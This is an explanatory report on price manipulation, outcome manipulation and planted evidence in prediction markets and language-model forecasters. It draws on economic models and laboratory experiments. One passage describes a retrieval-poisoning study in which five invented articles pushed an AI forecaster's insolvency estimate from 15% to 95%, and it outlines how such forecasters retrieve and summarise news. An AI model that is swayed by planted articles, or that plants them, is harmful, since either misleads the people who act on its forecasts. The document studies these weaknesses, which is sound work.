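# Whether attempts at manipulation improve or degrade forecasts, in prediction markets and in AI forecasters

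## How forecasts are manipulated and how their accuracy is measured

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and they read a contract's price as the probability of that event. An AI forecaster is a language-model system that searches for news on a question and returns a probability. Journalists, investors and officials may act on either forecast, so some people will want to change it.

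Suppose a forecast gives a bank a 20% chance of failing this year, and an investor who has bet against the bank's shares wants the forecast to be 60%. The investor can buy contracts on the failure until their price reaches 60 cents on the dollar, which requires money and traders willing to sell. Or the investor can publish a false story about missing reserves and wait for traders and AI forecasters to find it, which costs very little and requires no willing seller. The purchases may not make the forecast worse, because other traders can make money by pushing a wrong price back, and some economists argue that the attempt can even make the price more accurate. An AI forecaster that works alone has no traders to correct its forecast in this way.

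Much of the research on manipulation goes back to a political dispute in 2003. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a Policy Analysis Market, in which people would have traded contracts on Middle Eastern politics and economies, such as how fast Egypt's non-oil output would grow or whether US forces would leave a given country within two years. Two senators denounced it as betting on atrocities, and the Pentagon cancelled it within about a day. Critics feared that terrorists would profit by betting on their own attacks. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected instead that the market "could be subject to manipulation", a claim on which there was little systematic evidence at the time. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) took his objection as its starting point.

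### How a prediction market sets a price

The basic contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, calls these "event contracts". A trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening values the contract at 30 cents. If the price is 20 cents, the trader expects to gain 10 cents on each contract bought. If the price is 40 cents, the trader would rather sell. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it, until nobody expects enough profit from another trade.

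This is why people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%. That reading assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, think this is reasonable when the sums are small. It can fail if the event makes traders richer or poorer. A contract that pays out in a financial crash is worth more to most people than its probability, because they have less money in a crash and value each dollar more. Not every trader has to be rational, as long as the marginal traders, whose trades set the price, are. The economist Charles Manski was more doubtful. In his 2005 model, a price reveals only a wide interval in which the traders' average belief lies. A price is therefore a probability in a somewhat loose sense, and the case for reading it as one depends partly on how accurate past prices have been.

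Trading after the Policy Analysis Market's cancellation shows how a price can respond to new information. The online exchange TradeSports listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office behind the project, left his post by the end of August 2003. It first traded at around $40. On July 31, reports cited Pentagon insiders who expected him to resign, and the price rose to about $80 within minutes, hours before the news was widely known. It fell back towards $50 as August passed without a resignation date. On August 12, Poindexter announced that he would leave on August 29, and the contract closed at $96.

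Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers. On Polymarket, a large prediction-market exchange, the displayed price is the midpoint between the best bid (the most anyone offers to pay) and the best ask (the least anyone will accept). With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, the site shows 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead. A new market has no price until one person's offer for a Yes contract and another's offer for a No contract add up to a dollar. In Polymarket's own example, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, and the exchange uses the dollar to create one contract for each of them.

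To raise the price from 20 to 60 cents, a buyer therefore has to buy every contract offered in between, which may not be many in a thin order book. The display rule also allows a cheaper way to move the displayed price. In the example above, a new bid at 39 cents would raise it to 39.5% before any trade took place, though the bidder risks having someone sell to them at 39 cents.

Some markets use an automated market maker in place of a book, or alongside one. This is a program that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade. The standard design comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*; Robin Hanson is the economist whose work inspired the Policy Analysis Market. For an event with two outcomes, the price of Yes is

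price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No contracts that traders hold (plus a constant that fixes the opening price), and b is a number that the market's sponsor picks. A large b makes the price hard to move. Take b = 1,000. Moving the price from 20% to 60% means buying about 1,792 Yes contracts for about $693. If the event happens, the buyer collects $1,792 and is $1,099 ahead; if it does not, the $693 is gone. Where the true chance really is 20%, the buyer loses $335 on average. A trader who then moves the price back to 20% gains $335 on average. That second trader is, in effect, the buyer's counterparty, the person who gains what the first one loses. With b = 100, all of these sums shrink to a tenth.

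The parameter b measures liquidity, which is how much people can trade before the price moves by a given amount. In an order book, liquidity comes from standing offers, so it can vanish when traders withdraw them. Hanson's market maker never withdraws its offers, and b sets in advance the most that the sponsor can lose.

Economists distinguish informed traders, who have learned something about a contract's true value, from noise traders, whose orders carry no information about it. A noise trader may be betting for fun or on a favourite party. Informed traders need noise traders because nobody profits from trading with people who know just as much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz observed that TradeSports contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and the future of the papacy drew hardly any trade, although the topics were interesting, and attributed this to traders' fear of insiders. They suggested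 that a sponsor could subsidise a market by adding noise trades. Someone who buys only to move the price also trades without information about the event, and the theory that manipulators can help a market starts from this similarity.

### Prices, outcomes and evidence

Price manipulation is trading to move a market's price for a reason other than profit on the contract. On October 15, 2004, the TradeSports contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within three minutes, and the exchange later confirmed that one investor's large trades had caused the drop. Some commentators thought the trades were meant to make Bush look like a loser.

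Outcome manipulation means making a bet pay by changing the event itself, or the source or price the exchange uses to settle the contract. In the extreme case, a terrorist buys contracts on an attack and then carries it out. Fear of this led to the cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought the fear was misplaced in that case, partly because the markets would have been too small for a terrorist to make much money.

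Planted evidence is false or distorted information that someone publishes so that forecasters or traders will act on it. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked an AI forecaster for the probability that Tether, the company behind a widely used digital dollar, would be insolvent in 2025. Its forecast rose from 15% to 95% after they added five invented articles about reserve shortfalls and regulators' findings to the news it searched. The market price at the time was 9%, and Tether did not become insolvent.

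A price manipulator ends up holding contracts that cost more than they are worth, and the further the price has moved, the more the manipulator can expect to lose. An outcome manipulator, by contrast, holds contracts that are about to pay out. Someone who plants a story doesn't need to hold any contracts.

The best-known findings that markets resist manipulation concern price manipulation only. Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote that the profit motive had usually been enough to defeat it, and that none of the known attempts had much visible effect on prices beyond a short transition. Rhode and Strumpf reached a similar conclusion about political markets, but they defined their subject as uninformed trades meant to change a price, which excludes rigging an outcome or forging a news report. Wolfers and Zitzewitz did, however, expect markets to do poorly when public information is "selective, inaccurate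 or misleading". They pointed to the contracts on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, where traders were as easily misled as the general public.

### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

Lu and Zhang's system follows a design that is common in research and, they say, representative of systems in use. It starts with a yes-or-no question, the rules for settling it, and a date.

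1. The language model writes search queries, five of them in this case, and the system adds the question itself.
2. In the retrieval step, a search program compares the queries with a store of news articles and pulls out the 20 closest in meaning, all from before the forecast date.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps only those above a threshold, up to a fixed number.
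4. The model condenses the surviving articles into bullet points.
5. The model reasons its way to a probability five separate times, and the system takes the median.

The bots that the forecasting site Metaculus runs as a baseline are simpler but have the same basic structure. They search the internet, give a model a prompt of about 30 lines, collect five forecasts and aggregate them. Before giving its number, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The best bots do more research. According to its maker, the winner in spring 2026 ran several search services side by side and had a model read screenshots of the pages that would settle each question.

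Taking the median of five runs reduces the effect of randomness in the model's reasoning, but it does not correct an error in the articles, because all five runs read the same summary.

AI forecasters have become good very quickly. Metaculus sets teams of bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers the bots cannot see. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). On a question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A deficit of 0.26 points means that if the professionals gave the right answer 50%, the bots gave it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the deficit was 20 points, which is equivalent to the professionals giving the right answer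 50% and the bots giving it roughly 41%.

Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, but AI systems are clearly catching up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, provides similar evidence from a separate benchmark. Both comparisons measure how well the systems forecast from ordinary news, and neither was designed to test what happens when someone writes news to influence them.

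### What counts as a worse forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. If the bank in the opening example survives, a 20% forecast of failure scores 0.2² = 0.04 and a 60% forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36. If the bank fails, the 60% forecast does better, scoring 0.16 against 0.64, so one question shows very little about accuracy. Over many banks with a true failure rate of 20%, the honest 20% forecast averages 0.16 and the inflated 60% forecast averages 0.32.

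On the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang used, market prices scored 0.074, and their best forecaster scored 0.184 before any attack. Only 15% of those questions resolved Yes, so answering "15%" every time would have scored 0.127. Lu and Zhang's small open models are clearly much less accurate than the bots at the top of the Metaculus table.

Direction accuracy is a cruder measure than the Brier score. It is the share of forecasts that fall on the correct side of 50%, whatever their confidence. The two measures can disagree. If manipulation moves a forecast from 20% to 45% on an event that never happens, direction accuracy stays the same, but the Brier score for that question worsens from 0.04 to about 0.20. Moving the forecast from 49% to 51% puts it on the wrong side of 50% but raises the Brier score by only 0.02.

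An attempt at manipulation may move a forecast, make it less accurate on average, or mislead the person relying on it. These possible effects need to be assessed separately, but people who argue about manipulation often conflate them.

The easiest effect to establish is that a forecast moved, but this requires a baseline. Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasters twice on the same questions with no attack, and its answers differed by 0.06 on average, so a shift of that size after an attack is not evidence that the attack caused it.

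Manipulation can also change a forecast a lot and make it more accurate. If a forecaster habitually overestimates the chance of dramatic events, false stories that make those events look unlikely will improve its score. This happened to one of Lu and Zhang's systems, whose score improved from 0.250 to 0.217. The improvement is luck, and it doesn't help anyone who relies on the system for a question where the false story makes the wrong outcome look more likely.

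Whether a forecast misleads someone depends on when they look at it and what they do with it. Good average accuracy on 500 other questions doesn't help a company deciding whether to keep its cash in Tether. Manipulation can also succeed even if the price soon recovers. The Bush contract was back near its old level within minutes, and Rhode and Strumpf calculate that the trader lost over a tenth of the money. But the plunge got wide press coverage for an outlay of about $20,000, when a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000.

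## Why an attempt to move a market price can make it more accurate

The argument that manipulation can help a market starts from the fact that a manipulator's losses go to the people who trade the other way. When an investor sold Bush contracts down to 10 in October 2004, anyone who bought at the bottom held contracts worth about five times what they had paid within minutes. But traders who undo a push only return the price to where it would have been anyway. For the price to end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulation, the chance to win the manipulator's money has to attract informed people who would otherwise have stayed away.

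### What a push costs

Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, and a manipulator wants to raise its price from 50 to 80 cents in a market run by Hanson's automated market maker with b = 100. The manipulator has to buy 138.6 Yes contracts, which cost $91.60 and are worth $69.30 on average, so the expected loss is $22.30. A trader who knows the true chance can return the price to 50 cents by buying 138.6 No contracts for $47.00, and expects to gain the same $22.30.

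Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, write the market maker's rule in a form that makes these sums easy. A trader who moves the price from p to q ends up with b ln(q/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The manipulator above therefore either wins $47.00 or loses $91.60. If p is the true chance, the average loss is

expected loss = b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

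The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It grows faster than the price change does. Moving the price from 50 to 60 cents costs $2.04 on average. Moving it to 80 cents, three times as far, costs eleven times as much, and moving it to 95 cents costs $83. A manipulator who wants to keep the price at 80 cents has to pay again after every correction, so ten rounds would cost $223 on average and require $916 in cash.

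Traders have less incentive to correct small distortions. If the price is 55 cents when it should be 50, a trader who corrects it ties up $9.53 for an expected gain of 50 cents, or about 5%. If the contract settles in a year, a savings account might pay nearly as much with no risk. If the price is 80 cents instead, the expected return is 47%, and somebody will probably make the trade.

These figures also assume that the second trader knows the true chance is 50%. Someone who sees the price jump from 50 to 80 cents might reasonably suspect that the buyer has heard some news, and leave the price alone.

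### Hanson and Oprea's manipulator

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, modelled a market in which nobody can tell directly whether an order comes from a manipulator or from a trader with news. They adapted Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which finance researchers still use to study how information gets into prices.

To see how a Kyle market works, imagine a contract that pays $1 for each percentage point of the vote that a candidate wins. The public estimate is 50 points. Informed traders have found out more than the public knows, and they decide how many contracts to buy or sell. Noise traders submit random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all these orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the contract's value given that total:

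price = public estimate + λ × (total orders − expected total orders)

Here λ (lambda) is the amount by which one unexpected contract moves the price. A surprising number of buy orders may mean that informed traders have good news, or that noise traders happen to be buying. The market maker cannot tell which, so he moves the price only part of the way to the level that good news would justify. Informed traders limit their orders to avoid moving the price too far against themselves.

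Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who cares about trading profit but also wants the price to be near some target. The manipulator acts as if missing the target carried a quadratic penalty, k × (price − target)², so missing by 10 points is penalized four times as much as missing by 5. The other traders know k, the strength of this preference, but they know only the target's average and variance, not the target itself.

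The average target does not matter. Suppose the manipulator is a party donor whom everyone expects to buy 30 contracts. The market maker subtracts 30 from the total before setting the price, so if the donor buys 30, the price does not change. If the donor buys nothing and λ is 0.2, the total is 30 lower than expected and the price falls by $6, so the donor has to spend money just to keep it where it was.

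Other traders can't correct for the unpredictable part of the donor's trading, so it acts as noise, and informed traders profit from noise. Hanson and Oprea found that a larger variance in the manipulator's target price can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the return to informed trading and so encourages more traders to become informed. Their 2004 working paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, had presented the same result under a bolder title.

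### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A simplified Kyle market illustrates how large the effect could be. The numbers below don't come from Hanson and Oprea. In this version, the unpredictable part of the donor's orders is purely random, and each trader either pays for perfect information or stays out.

The formulas come from Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*. If V is the variance of the contract's value and n perfectly informed traders compete, then on average

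profit of each informed trader = (s.d. of value × s.d. of noise) / ((n + 1)√n)

variance that remains after trading = V / (n + 1)

where s.d. stands for standard deviation. The remaining variance is the average squared error of the price, so it is a close relative of the Brier score.

Suppose both standard deviations are 10, so V = 100, and the information costs $18. A single informed trader would earn $50. Two would earn $23.57 each, which still covers the cost, but three would earn only $14.43 each. Two traders therefore enter, and the remaining variance is 33.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 5.8 percentage points.

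When the donor tries to distort the price, the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 20. Four informed traders can now earn $20 each, while five would earn only $14.91 each, so four enter. The remaining variance falls to 20 and the typical error to 4.5 points, so the donor's attempt makes the price more accurate on average.

All of this improvement comes from the two extra traders. If there had been two informed traders in both cases, the remaining variance would have been 33.3 in both. The reason is easiest to see with one informed trader, as in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3*. Doubling the noise makes the orders harder to interpret, but it also hides the informed trader better, so that trader doubles the size of the order. The two effects cancel exactly, and half the original variance remains however much noise there is.

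To make a price more accurate, manipulation has to attract new research, and research takes time. People who happen to be watching can profit from an unexpected three-minute raid, but nobody has time to commission a poll in response. Manipulation is much more likely to help when the manipulator's interest in the price is well known and long-running.

The size of the manipulation matters too. To double the total noise, the donor's orders need a standard deviation of 17.3 contracts, because independent variances add. That is more than everyone else's noise combined. If the donor raised the total only from 10 to 12, a third trader still couldn't cover the $18, and accuracy wouldn't change. Hanson and Oprea let traders choose how much information to buy, which avoids such jumps in accuracy.

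It is also generous to assume that traders have perfect information. If each trader's information has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the uncertainty about the vote itself, Dridi and Germain's formulas still give two traders before the donor arrives and four afterwards. The remaining variance then falls from 60 to 43, a drop of 29%, compared with 40% under perfect information.

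The donor pays for nearly all of this. Before the donor arrives, the noise traders together lose $47 on average. Afterwards, the donor loses $60 and the other noise traders lose only $20, because the extra trading makes each order move the price less (λ falls from 0.47 to 0.2). The donor is in effect subsidising the market, much as Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested a sponsor might do on purpose.

### Average accuracy and the price on a given day

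Hanson made the argument for a general audience in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The journalist Matt Yglesias had complained that coal and oil interests would gladly lose money in a climate prediction market to weaken support for clean-energy laws. Hanson replied that such manipulators would be good for the market, and that people who think this is impossible are confusing two questions.

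A manipulator who buys more raises the price ex post, meaning with everyone else's actions held fixed. In the example, a donor who buys 20 more contracts than people expected raises the price by $4, which makes it $4 too high on average. But the possibility of a manipulator makes the price more accurate ex ante, meaning averaged over everything the manipulator might want and the other traders might know. The average squared error is 20 instead of 33.3, including the days on which the donor succeeds.

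Both statements are true. The average matters to someone deciding whether to rely on this kind of market for hundreds of decisions, but a voter who saw a single price one evening could have been misled by it.

One reader of the post asked why the market wouldn't also neutralise insiders, since other traders cannot tell an insider's order from a manipulator's. Hanson replied only that the reader should look again at the distinction between ex ante and ex post. In the Kyle market, the market maker does treat the two orders identically, and each contract an insider buys moves the price less after the donor arrives. But there are now more insiders, and each trades more, so the price ends up reflecting 80% of the gap between the public estimate and the true value, up from 67%.

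### Manipulators whom nobody expects

Hanson wrote that the theory was not "an absolute guarantee". In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader quoted a passage from the paper that lists its assumptions. Traders are risk-neutral, have no budget limits or trading costs, and get no hints about what other traders have learned. There is one rational manipulator, and everybody knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. The reader, a software engineer, complained that the model was useless for real markets because it assumed unlimited budgets and that everybody knew the strength of the manipulator's motive. Hanson replied that an exactly realistic model would be unworkable.

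That reply is fair as far as it goes, but the result in the Kyle example depends heavily on market participants knowing about the manipulator. If the same donor traded in the same way and nobody suspected it, no new traders would enter, and the market maker would keep treating surprising orders as mostly news.

| Standard deviation of noise | What traders believe it is | Informed traders | Average squared error |
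|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no donor) | 10 | 2 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 | 20, but nobody new has time to enter | 2 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 100 |

People who ignored the market and used the public estimate would have an error of 100. The same donor can make the price considerably better or worthless, depending on what other traders believe. The market also loses its protection against a predictable bias, so if the unsuspected donor buys 30 contracts on average, the price is about $14 too high on average. In a market that ran for months, traders would presumably notice the excess orders, but a short attack might be over before they did.

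In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham (2014) criticized Hanson and Oprea's result, arguing that it is not very surprising that traders who know the manipulator's average target can cancel it out. They also pointed out that the result does not carry over to automated market makers like Hanson's, and they built a model for that case.

The manipulator in the model cares only about the final price, not about losing money. The motivating example is a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper, in which an assistant professor up for tenure would gladly pay more than $1 to push up the price of a $1 contract on that paper. The manipulator trades first. An honest trader then sees the new price and decides how much of the move to believe, based on how likely it seems that the first trader was a manipulator.

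Suppose an event has a 50% chance. An honest first trader would have good news 10% of the time, and good news would justify a price of 90 cents. The second trader has no news.

- If the second trader knows that the first is a manipulator, the second trader ignores the move and sets the price at 50 cents. The manipulator achieves nothing.
- If the second trader has no suspicion at all, the manipulator pretends to have good news and the price stays at 90 cents.
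- If the second trader thinks there is a 20% chance that the first is a manipulator, a move to 90 cents is more likely to be a fake than real, because real good news is rare. The second trader puts the chance of real news at 29% and sets the price at about 61 cents.

Partial suspicion keeps some information out of the price even when there is no manipulator, because an honest trader with good news also gets the price only to 61 cents. In Huang and Shoham's full model, good news can come in several grades, and the manipulator doesn't always imitate the best one, since an extreme claim may be too suspicious. Whoever trades last can set any price, even if everyone knows that trader is a manipulator.

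Chen and colleagues also let a trader with an outside motive go first, but their trader has real information and cares about money. Their example is a drug company that trades in a market on the severity of the coming flu season, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the price to decide how much vaccine to buy. If everyone knows about the company's motive, the market can still reveal everything the company knows. The company makes its trade credible by taking a loss that would be worthwhile only if its information were what the trade suggests. Even then, full revelation isn't certain, because the model also has equilibria in which the company trades the same way whatever it knows. If traders are unsure whether the motive exists, and the motive is strong enough, the market cannot reveal everything the company knows.

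Both papers fix the number of traders in advance, so the benefit Hanson and Oprea describe could not have appeared in either. They do show what happens once new traders no longer have time to join.

More newcomers seeking information can also make manipulation easier, as Aggarwal and Wu (2006) found in their study of stocks. These traders look for information partly in other people's trades, and they compete to buy the shares that a manipulator is pushing up. In the US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement cases that Aggarwal and Wu collected, the manipulators were typically insiders, brokers and others who might plausibly have known something. In Hanson and Oprea's model, by contrast, newcomers pay to learn about the contract's value directly and can't get hints about what others know.

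Huang and Shoham also proposed a defence for markets where traders don't suspect manipulation. The exchange limits how far a trader can move the price in one turn, and ends trading once all but one trader have finished. An honest trader with moderate information soon reaches the price they believe is right and stops, but a manipulator faking an extreme belief keeps pushing. In simulations with two traders, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time in most settings, compared with 50% without limits. Small limits sometimes reduced the error to a tenth of its level without limits. The limits helped much less when the honest traders also had very good news, because they then looked like manipulators.

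### Manipulators with more money than everyone else

A single trader who knows the truth can correct any price if they have an unlimited budget, but when budgets are limited, the correction may stop early. In the first example, bringing the price back from 80 to 50 cents took $47. If the informed traders had $10 between them, they could bring it down only to 72 cents.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. The correcting trade in that example loses the whole $47 half the time. A trader with $100, who weighs a halving of wealth as heavily as a doubling, would stop buying when the price reached about 66 cents. *Risk Aversion, Market Liquidity, and Price Efficiency* (Subrahmanyam, 1991) studies a market like Kyle's in which the informed traders and market makers are risk-averse, and finds that more noise trading makes prices less accurate. Informed traders no longer increase their orders in full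 proportion to the noise, so they don't fully offset it as they do in the risk-neutral case. Many small traders could share the risk, which is probably the best reason to think the problem is manageable in a popular market.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015) observed that prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money, who need not be the best informed, but that this partly corrects itself over time as people who bet badly lose their money. In Siemroth's model of election markets, wealthy traders acquire more information because they have the most to gain from it, and a few of them can move the price in the right direction. That argument doesn't apply to a wealthy trader whose aim is to move the price.

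Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated such a trader in a market where 100 ordinary bettors trade for 100 rounds before an election. Each round, every bettor receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the candidate's true standing, combines it with their previous belief, and places an order based on the resulting belief, the price, and the money they have available. The researchers then added a "whale", a bettor with a large share of all the money and a fixed, mistaken belief.

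If the other bettors are right on average, buying and selling balance when

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

A whale with 30% of the money who values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents therefore raises the price by 3 cents. Smart and colleagues concluded that the whale needs about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, and that markets are fairly resilient. But that threshold comes from simulations in which the whale is wrong by only 10 cents. By the same formula, a whale who values the contract at 90 cents would need only 10% of the money to cause the same 4-cent error. Somebody trying to move a price might well trade as if they held such an extreme valuation.

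The distortion is worse if the other bettors follow the price. Suppose they give the price a weight of 75% and their own accurate information 25%. At the price where orders balance, a whale with 30% of the money now moves the price by 63% of the whale's error instead of 30%. If the whale values a 50-cent contract at 90 cents, the price rises by about 25 cents instead of 12. In the simulations, a small or moderate tendency to follow the price made little difference to how quickly the market recovered from a shock. When bettors looked only at the price, the market recovered more slowly and the price oscillated.

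Smart and colleagues also found that well-informed bettors earned more when the whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. But in the simulation the number of bettors is fixed and their information is free, so those profits can't attract anyone else, and the market can at best recover fully.

Smart and colleagues note that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that strictly limited each trader's position. PredictIt's limit was $3,500 in 2025. In October 2024 its competitor Kalshi advertised trades of up to $7 million per contract for individuals and $100 million for large institutions. Smart and colleagues favour limits in election markets. Limits restrain whales, but they also restrain a well-funded trader who knows that the whale is wrong, so a low limit may not make the price more accurate.

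### The self-correction conditions

Other traders can undo a manipulation only if five conditions hold. For the price to end up more accurate than it was originally, people must also expect the manipulation early enough to gather more information than they otherwise would have. The five conditions can also serve as a test for a forecaster that is not a market, such as an AI system.

1. **A stake that grows with the distortion.** The manipulator has to risk more money the further the forecast moves from the truth. Trades have this property. A bid that changes the displayed midpoint on Polymarket may cost nothing if nobody accepts it.
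2. **A reward for correcting it.** Whoever pushes the forecast back has to gain by doing so, and the gain has to exceed the cost of the research and of tying up the money.
3. **Independent information.** Somebody must be able to find out that the forecast is wrong without relying on the forecast itself, on the manipulator's trades, or on other people who have been relying on them.
4. **Enough capital and time.** The people who know better need enough money to outweigh the manipulator, and they need to act before anyone uses the forecast.
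5. **Settlement on the truth.** The contract has to pay according to what actually happened. Every model described above takes this for granted, and economists have separate models for traders who can change the outcome. If a manipulator can alter the event or the official ruling on it, the traders who bet on the truth lose their money.

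## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In laboratory markets, economists choose what the asset is worth, decide what each trader knows about it, and pay some of the traders to distort the price. They can then compare the price with the asset's actual value, and with prices in markets that had no manipulator. These comparisons are hard to make in real markets, because nobody knows an event's true probability and manipulators rarely admit what they are doing.

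The results of five experiments of this kind differ on how much harm manipulators do. None could have shown the benefit that Hanson and Oprea predicted, because the experimenters fixed the number of traders and handed out the information for free. The experiments test the weaker claim that traders already in the market undo the damage.

### Discounting a known bias

The earliest of the five is *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006). Over eight sessions, they had 96 students trade an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Following a 1988 design by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, they told half of the traders one of the two values the asset did not have, and told the rest the other one. If it was worth 40, for example, half knew it wasn't worth 0 and half knew it wasn't worth 100. No trader knew the exact value, but the two clues together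 were enough to determine it.

In some sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew that these traders wanted a high price.

The manipulators bid higher, as intended, but the other traders became willing to accept lower prices. Half of the market was paid to push the price up, so a high bid was weak evidence that the asset was valuable, and traders had less reason to hold out for more. The median price was 60.9 without manipulators and 55 with them.

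Economists still cite this result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises it as traders discounting the biased orders and "leaving accuracy intact". The evidence for that is fairly weak. The average squared error of the price was 88.95 lower with manipulators, a slight improvement on a scale where a 10-point error counts as 100. But the p-value was 0.739, so if manipulation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four.

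That p-value implies that the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 610 to an increase of about 430. An increase of 430 would turn a typical error of 30 points into one of 36. The experiment detected no harm, but it could easily have missed a moderate amount, and it does not show that manipulators made the price more accurate.

Prices also tracked the asset's value poorly in both conditions, which left the manipulators little accuracy to destroy.

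### What observers make of a distorted price

Manipulators usually try to move the price in order to change somebody's mind. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) therefore added people who watched the market and made forecasts from it. *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, Tila and Porter, gives the fullest account of the design.

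Eight traders exchanged tickets worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private clue that had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right value. Someone who saw all eight clues, with six pointing the same way, could be 94% sure of the value. Five observers had no clues, but they saw every bid, ask and trade as it happened. At the end of each round they guessed whether the tickets were worth 0 or 100, and earned money only if they were right.

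In the manipulation sessions, four of the eight traders had a target value of 0 or 100, and each of them earned a bonus for every observer who guessed it. The target changed from round to round, so the other traders had no constant bias to subtract. The manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when the target was 100 but had no effect on the price when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

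Despite that finding, manipulators could have swayed observers considerably, because the target matched the true value in half of the rounds. Suppose observers are right 74% of the time, and manipulators make them 10 points more likely to guess the target. Observers will then be right 84% of the time when the target is true and 64% when it is false, so their average accuracy will still be 74%.

Tila and Porter then showed the trading records from these sessions to new forecasters, who worked alone or in groups of three. The forecasters saw a chart of completed trades and only the last bid and ask. The table gives the share of forecasts that matched the choice of someone who had seen all the clues, in rounds where six of the eight clues agreed. The figures follow from Tila and Porter's regression.

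| What forecasters saw | No manipulators | Four manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid, ask and trade as it happened | 74% | 68% |
| Chart of prices | 69% | 53% |
| Chart of prices, deciding in groups of three | 60% | 51% |

In the first row, manipulators reduced the accuracy even of observers who saw everything. The reduction is statistically significant in this regression (p = 0.006), although Oprea and colleagues had found no loss in the same sessions. With only three sessions of each kind, the result probably depends on the choice of statistical model.

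The second row is more worrying, because forecasters who saw only the prices did no better than a coin toss once manipulators were trading. The manipulators had distorted the bids and asks more than the prices, and Tila and Porter suggest that people who watched the orders arrive could see the attempted manipulation. Most people who come across a prediction-market forecast see only one number, perhaps in a news story, so they are in a worse position than either group.

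### Manipulators who want forecasters to be wrong

In both of these experiments the manipulators also kept their trading profits and bore their trading losses. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011; published in a journal in 2013) removed that restraint. Its example was a wealthy terrorist who wants to hide the target of an attack and doesn't care what the bets cost. Deck, Lin and Porter designed the experiment to favour the manipulator.

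Eight traders again received clues about whether a share was worth 0 or 100. Each clue was right two times in three, and each trader had 300 units of cash per period. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the share's true value. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, not on trading profits or losses. That pay could reach $12.50 in a three-minute period, while an ordinary trader's cash for the period was worth $1.50.

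Four students, all chosen from the better earners in earlier sessions, took turns as manipulator. The other participants knew that a manipulator might be active, but not when.

In each period, the forecasters divided 100 units between the two outcomes, which showed which outcome they favoured and how confident they were. The researchers compared both the market price and these investments with the full-information price, the probability that someone would give after seeing all eight clues.

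| Correlation with the full-information price | Ordinary market | Ordinary market, extra cash | Market with manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Investments of first-time forecasters | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| Investments of people who had forecast before | – | – | −0.03 |
| Investments of people who had traded before | – | – | 0.08 |

The extra-cash market gave traders as much money in total as the manipulated market had, so the added cash alone does not explain the collapse. Manipulators usually kept the price near the middle, on average 8 points from 50 instead of 16, rather than pushing it to the wrong extreme. The number of trades per period rose from 16 to 26, so forecasters saw a busy market even though its price gave almost no information about the outcome.

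The first-time forecasters apparently did worse than chance. Deck and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between these forecasters' investments and the true outcome (p = 0.023), which would mean that the forecasters would have earned more by investing the opposite way.
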